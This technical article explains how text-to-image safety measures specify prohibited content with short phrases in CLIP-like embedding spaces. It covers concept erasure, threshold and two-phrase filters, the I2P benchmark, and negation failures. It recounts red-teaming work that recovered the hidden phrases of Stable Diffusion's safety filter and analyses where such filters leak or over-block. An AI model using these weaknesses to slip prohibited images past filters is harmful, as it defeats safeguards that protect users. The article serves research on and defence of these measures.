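# Specifying prohibited content as short text phrases in an embedding space

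## How a text phrase becomes a vector and then a prohibition

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers usually want to prevent some kinds of picture, such as pornography, gore, imitations of a living artist's style, or trademarked cartoon characters. One way to do this is to write a short target phrase, such as "violence" or "nudity", which a neural network turns into a list of numbers called an embedding. A safety measure then blocks anything whose embedding is close to the phrase's, or steers generation away from it. This saves developers the work of collecting and labeling example images.

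The target concept is the content that the writer of a phrase wants to keep out, whatever words describe it. The phrase may not capture that concept exactly. Prohibited content may appear even though the prompt never named it (leakage). The measure may work for the phrase itself but less well for other words with the same meaning (paraphrase sensitivity). It may also remove permitted content that happens to lie near the phrase in the embedding space (over-broad suppression). These problems depend heavily on the concept. Pikachu is a narrow concept whose instances look alike, whereas violence is broad. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range of violence with bloodshed, gunfights and riots.

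### Matching pictures with captions

Much of the research uses embeddings from CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI released in 2021. Contrastive training gives matching items similar embeddings and mismatched items dissimilar ones. To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them together (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

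For example, a batch might contain photographs of a dog, a bicycle and a bowl of soup, each with its caption. The image encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A learned matrix for each encoder then maps its vectors so that all six have the same number of entries, and the program scales each vector to length 1. It then compares every photograph with every caption, which gives nine similarities, three between a photograph and its own caption and six between a photograph and a different photograph's caption.

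Training raises the similarities of the three matching pairs and lowers those of the six mismatched pairs. Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with the bicycle's and 0.10 with the soup's. The program multiplies these numbers by a learned factor, which starts at about 14, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The right caption receives about 0.77. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, roughly 0.26, and would be zero if the probability were 1. The program repeats this for each photograph, then does the same for each caption by comparing it with all the photographs, and averages the penalties. It then adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to lower the average and moves on to the next batch. The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so the grid contained more than a billion wrong pairings.

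The penalty depends only on differences within a row or column of the grid, so adding 0.1 to all nine similarities would not change it. Training therefore determines which caption fits a picture better than the others, but not the similarity at which a caption counts as true of a picture. Any filter with a fixed cut-off has to get that value some other way. The text encoder condenses the whole text, whether one word or a sentence of fifty, into a single vector taken from the marker that closes the text. Training does not specify what a category word covers, so the position of "violence" in the space depends on the pictures and captions in which the word, or its neighbours, happened to occur.

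The similarity in the grid is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three. The phrase "violence" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and a painting of a battle has the embedding (4, 4, 2), with length 6. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 16 + 0 = 28, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 30, gives a score of about 0.93. A photograph of a kitchen knife at (0, 3, 4) scores 12 / 25 = 0.48, and a clear sky at (0, 0, 5) scores 0. Doubling every entry of the battle painting's embedding would leave its score at 0.93, because the score depends only on the direction of the embeddings.

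### From noise to picture

CLIP only compares pictures with texts, so a一separate diffusion model, the type behind most current generators, produces the picture. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Stable Diffusion, the generator openly released in 2022 and used in most of the research below, typically takes around 50 such steps. It works on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end.

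A text encoder converts the prompt once into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The denoising network receives this sequence at every step. The procedure is otherwise the same as without text, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

On its own, this tends to give pictures that follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is guidance, which steers each step by adding or subtracting the network's predictions for different texts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard form. Their own networks drew pictures from class labels, such as a breed of dog, and in training they withheld the label at random with a fixed probability. Text-to-image generators treat the caption in the same way, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a text and without. During generation the program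 asks for both predictions and combines them:

ε̂(zₜ, c) = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

Here zₜ is the noisy picture at step t, c the embedding of the prompt and ∅ the empty text. The term ε(zₜ, c) is the noise that the network predicts with the prompt, and ε(zₜ, ∅) the noise it predicts without one. The guidance scale s sets how strongly the prompt counts, and ε̂ is the prediction that the program uses for the step. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) · ε(zₜ, c) − w · ε(zₜ, ∅), with s = 1 + w.)

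At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the plain prediction for the prompt. In practice s is much larger, and Cai and colleagues use 7.5 for most of their experiments. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the guided value at s = 7.5 is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Pictures made at this higher scale fit the text better and vary less.

The bracketed term is the difference that a text makes to the prediction. It matters for prohibitions because it is a direction, which a program can follow backwards or forwards. Ho and Salimans relate it to an implicit classifier. If the predictions were exact, the term would point towards changes that make the text a more probable label for the noisy picture. Real networks are inexact, and in general no actual classifier corresponds to the term. Moving "away from violence" therefore means moving away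 from whatever difference the word "violence" makes to the network's output for this picture at this step, which may not match anyone's definition of violence.

### Where a phrase can enter

A target phrase can act at four points between the prompt and the picture.

The prohibition can also be applied after generation, as a filter on the finished image. The program computes the image's CLIP embedding, compares it with the embedding of the phrase, and withholds the image if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Stable Diffusion came with such a filter. This does not change the generator, and anyone who runs the open code can switch the filter off.

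The phrase can also be applied earlier, as a subtraction during generation. A negative prompt replaces the empty text in the guidance formula, so each step moves away from that prompt. The safety guidance in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues) adds a third prediction, for the target phrase, to the usual two. Both methods need a guidance step, which some fast generators no longer have. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) explains that SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell were trained to reproduce the guided result in a single pass.

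A system can also enforce the prohibition by editing the text embedding before the denoising network receives it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a method named SAFREE, which detects toxic concepts in the prompt's embedding and removes them by orthogonal projection. The invented vectors from above illustrate the core of that operation. Suppose the prompt's embedding is (4, 4, 2) and the phrase's is (3, 4, 0). The part of the prompt's embedding that points in the direction of the phrase is (3.36, 4.48, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2), whose cosine similarity with the phrase is exactly 0. The subtraction also removes anything else the prompt expressed along that direction.

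Finally, a developer can change the generator's weights so that the phrase no longer produces what it used to. This is usually called concept erasure, though many researchers, including Cai and colleagues, also use the term for interventions during generation. Changing the weights is useful for open models because there is no separate component for a user to remove.

### Two designs for changing the weights

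One design retrains the network on a modified version of its own predictions. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced it as Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs the target phrase and no images. The program holds two copies of the denoising network, one frozen and one that training may alter. The alterable copy begins a picture from the target phrase and stops partway. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, with the phrase and without it, and the program computes a goal from the two predictions:

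goal = ε₀(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε₀(zₜ, c) − ε₀(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the prediction of the frozen copy, c is the embedding of the target phrase, and η is the strength of the erasure. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. With the earlier numbers and η = 1, the goal is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, whereas the original network would have predicted 0.5. The program adjusts the alterable copy until its prediction for the phrase is close to the goal. The original experiments used 1,000 rounds of adjustment. Afterwards, the phrase pushes the picture away from the content it used to produce.

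The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims to make each picture x less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the phrase:

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

where P₀ refers to the original model and P to the edited one. The standard for what counts as the target concept is therefore the original generator's own association with the phrase. If that association leaves out riots, the erasure receives no instruction about riots.

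How much a prohibition suppresses depends on which weights are trained, as well as on the wording of the phrase. In Stable Diffusion, text influences the picture through cross-attention layers, in which each region of the picture draws on the words relevant to it. The variant ESD-x alters only these layers, and its effect is largely confined to prompts that contain the phrase. ESD-u alters the remaining layers, which contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-u also removed some of Van Gogh's manner from other painters' styles, while ESD-x mostly left them alone. The choice is therefore a tradeoff between suppressing too much and letting prohibited content through. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without any mention in the prompt.

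The other design does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute the new weights in one step, in closed form, and the edit takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, works on two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a text embedding c into a key, which determines the regions of the picture where the word takes effect; the other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. The developer supplies a list E of target phrases, a replacement concept for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each of the matrices, UCE then looks for the new matrix W that minimises

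Σ over E of ‖W cᵢ − W₀ rᵢ‖² + Σ over P of ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

where W₀ is the old matrix, cᵢ the embedding of a target phrase, rᵢ the embedding of its replacement concept and cⱼ that of a preserved concept. The first sum asks that the target phrase should now give the output that the replacement used to give. The second asks that preserved concepts should give what they always gave. A problem of this form, least squares, has an exact solution:

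W = (Σ W₀ rᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit can also change concepts on neither list, as an example with two-entry vectors shows. Suppose W₀ leaves every vector unchanged, the target phrase is (1, 0), and (0, 1) is both the replacement and the only preserved concept. The solution maps the target to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. It also moves an unlisted concept from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), removing its component in the first direction. Because a matrix applies the same rule to all vectors, every text whose embedding leans towards the target phrase is moved too, unless the preservation list prevents it. This helps the edit cover synonyms of the phrase, but it also alters harmless concepts with similar embeddings.

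Erasing too many concepts with this method also degrades the model's other pictures. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000, and used CLIP to measure how well the model's pictures matched ordinary captions. The score was 31.3 for the unedited model, 30.1 after 100 artists were erased, and 21.1 after 500.

Unlike ESD, UCE requires an explicit choice of what should appear in place of the erased concept. The UCE paper replaces an artist's name with a general word such as "art", and "nudity" with the empty prompt. Lee and colleagues, who erase concepts by altering CLIP's text encoder and not the denoising network, could redirect "Van Gogh" to "painting" but found the choice of a reference concept for nudity inherently ambiguous. They instead took the difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without nudity, and subtracted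 it.

Both designs remain in use. *Haste Makes Waste?* describes the ESD objective as the main erasure term in many later fine-tuning methods, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still includes ESD and UCE among its baselines. Both designs suit newer generators less well. *Haste Makes Waste?* hypothesizes that the guidance built into few-step generators degrades the direction ESD relies on. UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but many recent generators have no separate cross-attention. Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein, whose approach *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) follows, place the text and image vectors in one sequence and let all of them attend to one another.

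### The text encoders of 2025 and 2026

Text encoders have changed too. According to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied on CLIP-style encoders, later ones adopted T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and the most recent often use large language models or vision-language models. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 combines T5 with a single summary vector from CLIP. FLUX.2, from late 2025, replaces these with Mistral or Qwen language models. The generator in Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, as its text encoder. *SeFi-Image* (2026) makes a similar choice, on the grounds that such models can handle long prompts, spatial relations and rare concepts. When Zeng and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators with different encoders, a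 modern CLIP variant performed worse than T5Gemma, a recent relative of T5.

CLIP still has several other uses. The pipeline behind Qwen-Image-2.0 discards training pairs whose image and caption have a low CLIP similarity. Researchers also use CLIP to judge whether an erasure succeeded. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to classify the pictures that edited generators produce. The experiments also use older generators than current products do. Both that study and the 2026 work of Cai and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which receives its prompts through CLIP alone. Much of the evidence on target phrases therefore concerns phrases in CLIP's space, and we can only infer how it applies to generators that process prompts with a language model.

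The change of encoder may matter less than it seems. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The averages keep the word's meaning and position but carry no information about the words around it. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as with the full embeddings. This suggests that generators often don't use most of the context that a language model adds, and a one-word target phrase offers little context to begin with. The tests covered counting, colours and spatial relations, but no safety phrases, so it is still unknown whether "harmful" acquires a more useful meaning in a newer encoder.

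### A test set and two detectors

Most studies of these measures use the same set of prompts, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues compiled. Its seven categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. To find prompts for these categories, the team chose 26 keywords and phrases (the appendix lists 25), from "theft" to "content meant to arouse sexual excitement". They entered each into Lexica, a search site for generated images, and took the prompts behind the first 250 results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, all written by real users for Stable Diffusion.

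Lexica ranks images by their CLIP similarity to the search query, so the test set, I2P, was itself selected using short phrases in an embedding space. Violent pictures that CLIP places far from "violence", "suffering" and the other keywords were unlikely to be included, and a measure that misses them would not score worse on I2P. Most of the prompts are harmless to read. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them, which makes the set suitable for measuring leakage.

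Researchers usually check the resulting pictures with two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet. Q16, which was trained on people's moral ratings of photographs, flags a wide range of inappropriate content but also tends to flag some unobjectionable pictures. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Schramowski and colleagues added it because Q16 does poorly on explicit nudity.

I2P percentages can be compared within a study but rarely between studies. Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 without protection and counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it. They found 40% inappropriate in the hate category and 35% in the sexual category. Cai and colleagues used the same generator and prompts but only one of the detectors, Q16, and report 21.2% for hate and 54.5% for sexual content. Dropping a detector can only lower a count, so the higher sexual figure must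 have another cause, perhaps the settings of the generator or of Q16.

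## The region around a phrase: similarity thresholds as a filter

A filter on finished pictures needs only a target phrase c and a threshold τ. It withholds every picture in the set

R(c, τ) = {x : cos(f(x), g(c)) > τ}

where f(x) is the image embedding of the picture x and g(c) is the text embedding of the phrase. Whatever the developer meant by "nude", the filter blocks the pictures whose similarity to that word exceeds τ, and only those.

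### What the phrase fixes and what it leaves open

Since only direction counts, all embeddings can be treated as points on a sphere. The phrase is one of these points, and the blocked pictures lie in a round cap centred on it. The width of the cap depends only on τ. The word "nude" gives no reason to choose 0.19 over 0.25, so the developer has to find a suitable value by looking at how real pictures score.

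Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more permitted ones. It doesn't change how pictures rank by similarity to the phrase, so if a medical photograph is closer to "nude" than some pornographic picture, every threshold that catches the pornographic picture also blocks the photograph. The region within the threshold also extends equally far from the phrase in every direction, whereas the target concept may extend far in one direction and hardly at all in another.

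### The gap between pictures and texts

The invented battle painting scored 0.93 with "violence", but real CLIP scores between pictures and texts are much lower. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports an average of 0.20. The main reason is that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, as *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed. In a sample of 5,000 captioned photographs, pairs of pictures had an average similarity of 0.47 and pairs of captions 0.51, regardless of their content. The centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Two unrelated captions are usually closer to each other than a picture is to its own caption, so a threshold that suits prompts does not work for pictures.

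Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the encoders' random initial weights, which already place their outputs in different narrow cones. Training then preserves the distance. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute more of the gap to training itself. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of embeddings coincided at first but separated almost immediately when the factor that multiplies the similarities was high, as it is in CLIP, where it reaches 100 by the end of training.

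They attribute the gap to the two encoders sharing no weights, which lets training push mismatched items apart by moving one whole group away from the other. When they also penalized similarity between mismatched items in the same group, such as two pictures, the gap shrank and CLIP still matched pictures with captions about as well. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that larger encoders mostly narrow the gap too, although it widened slightly again in some of the largest models.

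Small differences matter within the low range that remains. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* found that the scores of matching and mismatched pairs overlap heavily. The median lead of the right text over the highest-scoring wrong one was only 0.005.

Typical scores can also differ from phrase to phrase, since CLIP's training only ranks captions against one another. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) also reports that items differ in how close they lie to the rest of their group. Suppose harmless pictures score 0.14 on average with one phrase and 0.19 with another. A shared threshold of 0.19 would block few of them under the first phrase but about half under the second. Each phrase therefore needs its own threshold, unless someone first makes the scores comparable. *Open Vocabulary Multi-Label Video Classification* (2024) describes a model trained to make them comparable, which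 worked better with a single threshold than unmodified CLIP did.

### The seventeen phrases of Stable Diffusion

The best-documented example is the filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developers did not document it, and the public code contained 17 vectors and a threshold for each, but not the phrases behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the 17 phrases by embedding long lists of words with the public text encoder and looking for a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with a stored vector. Their closest matches for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. A list from LAION, the group whose picture collection Stable Diffusion was trained on, later confirmed the result. The developers said they had hidden the phrases to spare users the explicit words.

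All 17 phrases concern sexual content. Some, such as "nude" and "naked breast", name something visible, while others, including "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), "18+" and "uncensored", are labels people attach to material online.

The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them are 0.19. A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but in a space of 768 dimensions fewer than one in ten million random directions would score this high. Image embeddings are not random directions, however, and harmless images can easily reach 0.19.

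Three further vectors represent depictions of children, with phrases such as "young child". Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reproduces the code that uses them. The program first compares the picture with these three vectors. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the program adds 0.01 to the picture's scores for the 17 main phrases, which has the same effect as lowering their thresholds by 0.01. It then replaces the picture with a black image only if at least one of the 17 scores exceeds its threshold, so a match with a child phrase alone does not block a picture. For example, a picture that scores 0.185 with "nude" would normally pass, but the program blocks it if it also matches a child phrase.

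The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 15 times for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the results. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The blocked pictures they show all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also came close to "uncensored" and "18+". Some abstract images matched "nude", and the filter blocked Boykis's picture of dolphins. These isolated cases do not show how often the filter made such errors.

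Some of the filter's faults come from its list of phrases. The list had no phrase for violence or gore, so the filter did not block them, even in pictures of children. A developer could have added "violence" with one more vector and one more threshold, although a single word may represent such a varied category poorly. The filter stored only vectors, so users could not read what it covered, which made the omission harder to notice.

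The harmless pictures of Trump show a fault in the geometry. They lay inside the cap around "nsfw", a phrase that was on the list for a sensible reason. Raising its threshold would have released them, along with every forbidden picture that scored lower than they did and matched no other phrase. Removing the phrase would have released forbidden pictures too. An embedding also summarises the whole image, so a small forbidden part may change it only slightly.

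Errors of this kind can affect some groups more than others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that three widely used classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities.

### Comparing a picture with two phrases

A filter can do without a threshold if it compares each picture with an acceptable phrase as well as an unacceptable one. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, built such a filter. With u for the unacceptable phrase and a for the acceptable one, it blocks a picture x when

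cos(f(x), g(u)) > cos(f(x), g(a))

If a picture scores 0.21 with "violence" and 0.19 with "peaceful", the filter blocks it because the "violence" score is higher. Das and colleagues multiply both scores by 100 and convert them into probabilities, here 88% and 12%, but this doesn't change which is higher.

The advantage is easiest to see after scaling all embeddings to length 1. The condition then becomes

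f(x) · (g(u) − g(a)) > 0

Taking the difference between the two text embeddings removes whatever they have in common, including most of the gap between pictures and texts. The blocked region is now half of the sphere, and its boundary lies midway between the two phrases.

Comparing a picture's similarity to two opposing phrases only works if the phrases differ in the forbidden property and in little else. A photograph of a boxing gym is not peaceful, but it may well be permitted. The comparison also classifies pictures that have nothing to do with either phrase. A picture of a car park that scores 0.15 with "violence" and 0.14 with "peaceful" is classified as forbidden, although both scores are low.

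The choice of acceptable phrase therefore matters. Das and colleagues tried several opposites for each broad concept on a small validation set. For nudity, they considered "clothed" and "clean", and rejected "clothed" because it made the filter block acceptable pictures that showed a little bare skin. For a named character, they used the general category, such as "robot" for R2D2.

They then trained CLIP further to increase the separation between acceptable and unacceptable content, using ten prompts of each kind with one picture per prompt. The table gives the results for the finished filter. The classifier in the comparison is a small neural network on top of CLIP, trained on 776 labelled pictures.

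| Target concept | Acceptable phrase | Forbidden pictures missed by Espresso | Forbidden pictures missed by the classifier | Permitted pictures blocked by Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | clean | 14% | 39% | 1% |
| Violence | peaceful | 20% | 90% | 8% |
| Disturbing content | pleasing | 53% | 89% | 1% |
| Hateful content | loving | 42% | 100% | 6% |

The classifier blocked 1% of the permitted pictures for every concept. Espresso caught much more violent and hateful content than the classifier but made more false alarms on both. The miss rates may be too high, because the forbidden pictures came from I2P prompts, many of which produce harmless pictures. The false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in use, because Das and colleagues measured them on 200 captions of everyday scenes, few of which are likely to resemble violence or nudity.

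More precise wording helped with named characters. With "Nemo" as the unacceptable phrase and "fish" as the acceptable one, the additional training damaged CLIP's ability to match ordinary pictures with their captions, reducing similarities to 37% of their original level. When the unacceptable phrase was "Nemo fish", similarities stayed at 97% on a validation set, and the filter still caught the character. Das and colleagues attribute the damage to ambiguity, since Nemo is also the name of a ship's captain. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that when both phrases contain "fish", the difference between them consists mainly of what "Nemo" adds.

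Q16, a detector that many researchers use to judge generated pictures, also compares two similarities. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) describes Q16 as learning one vector for risky content and one for harmless content, then assigning each picture to the closer one. Learning the vectors removes the need to find a good pair of phrases, but it requires labelled examples, which using a target phrase was meant to make unnecessary.

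### Filtering prompts in a learned space

A similarity filter can also check the prompt before the generator makes an image. The filter then compares two text embeddings, which avoids the gap between pictures and texts, but a harmless prompt can still score higher than a harmful one. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured this with 578 target phrases. They had a language model write prompts containing the phrases, along with harmless versions of the same prompts. For example, "A man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed".

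The evaluation used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. AUC does not depend on any threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. Plain CLIP similarity reached 0.697 when the prompt contained the phrase itself and 0.587 when a synonym replaced it, so no threshold on these scores can make a good filter.

Latent Guard adds a small trainable network to CLIP's text encoder. The network takes a prompt and a target phrase, weights the prompt's words by their relevance to the phrase, and condenses the prompt into one vector. Training moves this vector towards the phrase if the prompt contains the concept, and away from it if the prompt is the harmless version of such a prompt. After training, the program compares each prompt with every phrase on the list and blocks it if any similarity exceeds a single threshold. The developer can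 add phrases to the list without retraining the network.

The AUC rose to 0.985 for prompts that contained the phrase and 0.914 for synonyms. On 145 phrases absent from training, it was 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain CLIP. Without the harmless versions in training, the AUC on synonyms fell to 0.607. The network evidently needs training examples that show the difference between a forbidden sentence and a nearly identical permitted one.

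Results on prompts from real users were weaker. Liu and colleagues mixed the I2P prompts with ordinary photo captions, and Latent Guard's AUC was 0.749. Plain CLIP scored 0.299, meaning it usually placed the harmless captions closer to the forbidden phrases than the I2P prompts were. One possible reason is that I2P prompts tend to be long and full of artistic style terms, while the captions are short, like the phrases.

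Even with the learned space, the filter still needs a long list of phrases. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the 145 unseen phrases, the filter's accuracy on the corresponding prompts fell from 0.867 to 0.620. Each phrase covers its near neighbours, so the filter largely fails to detect a concept with no phrase nearby.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Some new methods still rely on a single phrase. During generation, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) estimates the finished picture and compares that estimate with CLIP's vector for "nudity". For cartoon characters, it uses the character's name.

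Researchers also test for more kinds of content than Stable Diffusion's 17 phrases covered. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) count violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe, as well as sexual ones. They labeled the images in their experiments with the Moderation API classifier because it agreed best with human labels.

Other researchers have replaced the single phrase with many. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which describes collecting a large image set for training safety models, notes that a short category name often fails to represent the range of scenes a risk covers. Its pipeline compares each image with multiple descriptions in 55 classes and keeps the image if its best match passes a shared cut-off of 0.3. A shared cut-off is less of a problem here than in a filter, because an image the pipeline misses is only absent from the collection.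 *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) combines the ideas behind Espresso and Latent Guard. It adds a small network to CLIP to reshape the embedding space and compares each prompt with sets of harmful and harmless concepts.

More examples do not remove the conflict between catching forbidden content and sparing permitted content. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) studied this conflict in *Keep It CALM*, using 30 forbidden terms for each of the seven I2P categories. They first looked for a small set of directions in the text space that would capture forbidden content in general. Directions fitted to six categories captured the seventh much less well, and using more directions did not eliminate the difference.

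Park and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate forbidden terms from ordinary ones. It recognised 94.5% of unseen forbidden terms and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary ones. But it also flagged 27.0% of permitted terms from neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts. An evaluation that uses only everyday captions, as Espresso's did, would miss most of these errors. The same trends appeared in a larger CLIP model and in T5, so a newer text encoder alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

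## Why "no violence" is embedded close to "violence"

The phrases in Stable Diffusion's filter are all names for what the developers wanted to block, such as "nude", not prohibitions such as "no nudity", which is how most people would write the rule. A filter built on "no nudity" would work badly, because words like "no" and "without" barely change a CLIP embedding.

In the invented vectors from earlier, "violence" was at (3, 4, 0). If "no violence" is at (3, 4, −1), the two phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The battle painting at (4, 4, 2) then scores 0.85 with "no violence", and the clear sky at (0, 0, 5) scores −0.20. A program searching for pictures that match "no violence" would return the battle painting first.

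### What training rewards

People who write image captions seldom mention what is absent from the picture. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 414 million captioned images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. Only 0.7% of the captions contained one, and often the negation had nothing to do with the picture, as in a caption about changing a car battery without losing the settings.

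Even when a negation is relevant to the image, an encoder is rarely penalized for ignoring it. Suppose the dog photograph in the earlier batch of three has the caption "a dog without a collar". An encoder that ignores "without" still matches them, because no other caption mentions a dog, and its penalty stays at 0.26. Ignoring the word raises the penalty only if the batch also contains "a dog with a collar". The encoder would then give both captions a similarity of 0.30, so the probability of the right one would fall from 0.77 to 0.44 and the penalty would rise to 0.83. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that such pairs rarely appear in the same batch. An encoder can therefore usually achieve a low penalty by treating a caption as an unordered bag of words.

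Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that more captions with negation would not fully solve the problem. In their simplified model, the similarity of a text q and a picture i is a sum over concepts:

s(q, i) = Σ αc(i) · βc(q)

Here αc(i) is how strongly concept c appears in the picture, and βc(q) is the weight of that concept in the text. αc(i) is zero when the concept is absent and is never negative, because a picture cannot show the opposite of, say, a dog. If two pictures of a cat are identical except that one also contains a dog, their scores for the text "a cat without a dog" differ by α · β for "dog". The picture without the dog therefore scores higher only if the weight of "dog" in the text is negative.

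Pulling matching pairs together cannot produce that negative weight. The pictures paired with such captions contain no dogs, so the weight on "dog" doesn't affect how well the caption fits them. Embeddings also have a fixed length, so any weight on "dog" leaves less for "cat". The best weight on "dog" is therefore exactly 0, and the text encoder learns at most to ignore the dog.

This argument covers only half of contrastive training. The other half pushes mismatched pairs apart, which could in principle make the weight negative. But Kim and colleagues expect this half to teach the model a general shift shared by all negated captions, not to reject the particular thing each caption excludes.

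### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, the best-known measurement of the problem. It has about 79,000 test items built from photographs, videos and medical images. In one of its two main tasks, the model receives a picture and four descriptions and selects the description most similar to the picture. Each description states that something is present, that something is absent, or both. The objects missing from the picture are ones that often appear with the objects in it, so the negations are plausible. For a photograph of a person with no fork in view, the options are a person but no fork (the right answer), a fork but no person, a fork, and no person.

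Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best result was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Two newer joint-embedding models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better.

On VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP was right in 82% of cases when the correct description was a plain affirmation, but in only 3% when it was a plain denial, which is much worse than guessing. If a photograph shows a motorbike and no person, "There is no person in this image" is correct and "This image does not feature a motorbike" is false. An encoder that ignores "no" and "not" matches the photograph to the false sentence because that sentence mentions the motorbike. Most of the models often chose sentences that denied something visible in the picture.

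Alhamoud and colleagues found the same weakness in two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, which they tested on chest X-rays. The models first chose between two findings, such as lung opacity and a collapsed lung, and then between "shows lung opacity" and "does not show lung opacity". On the second task, accuracy was 15.8 points lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH.

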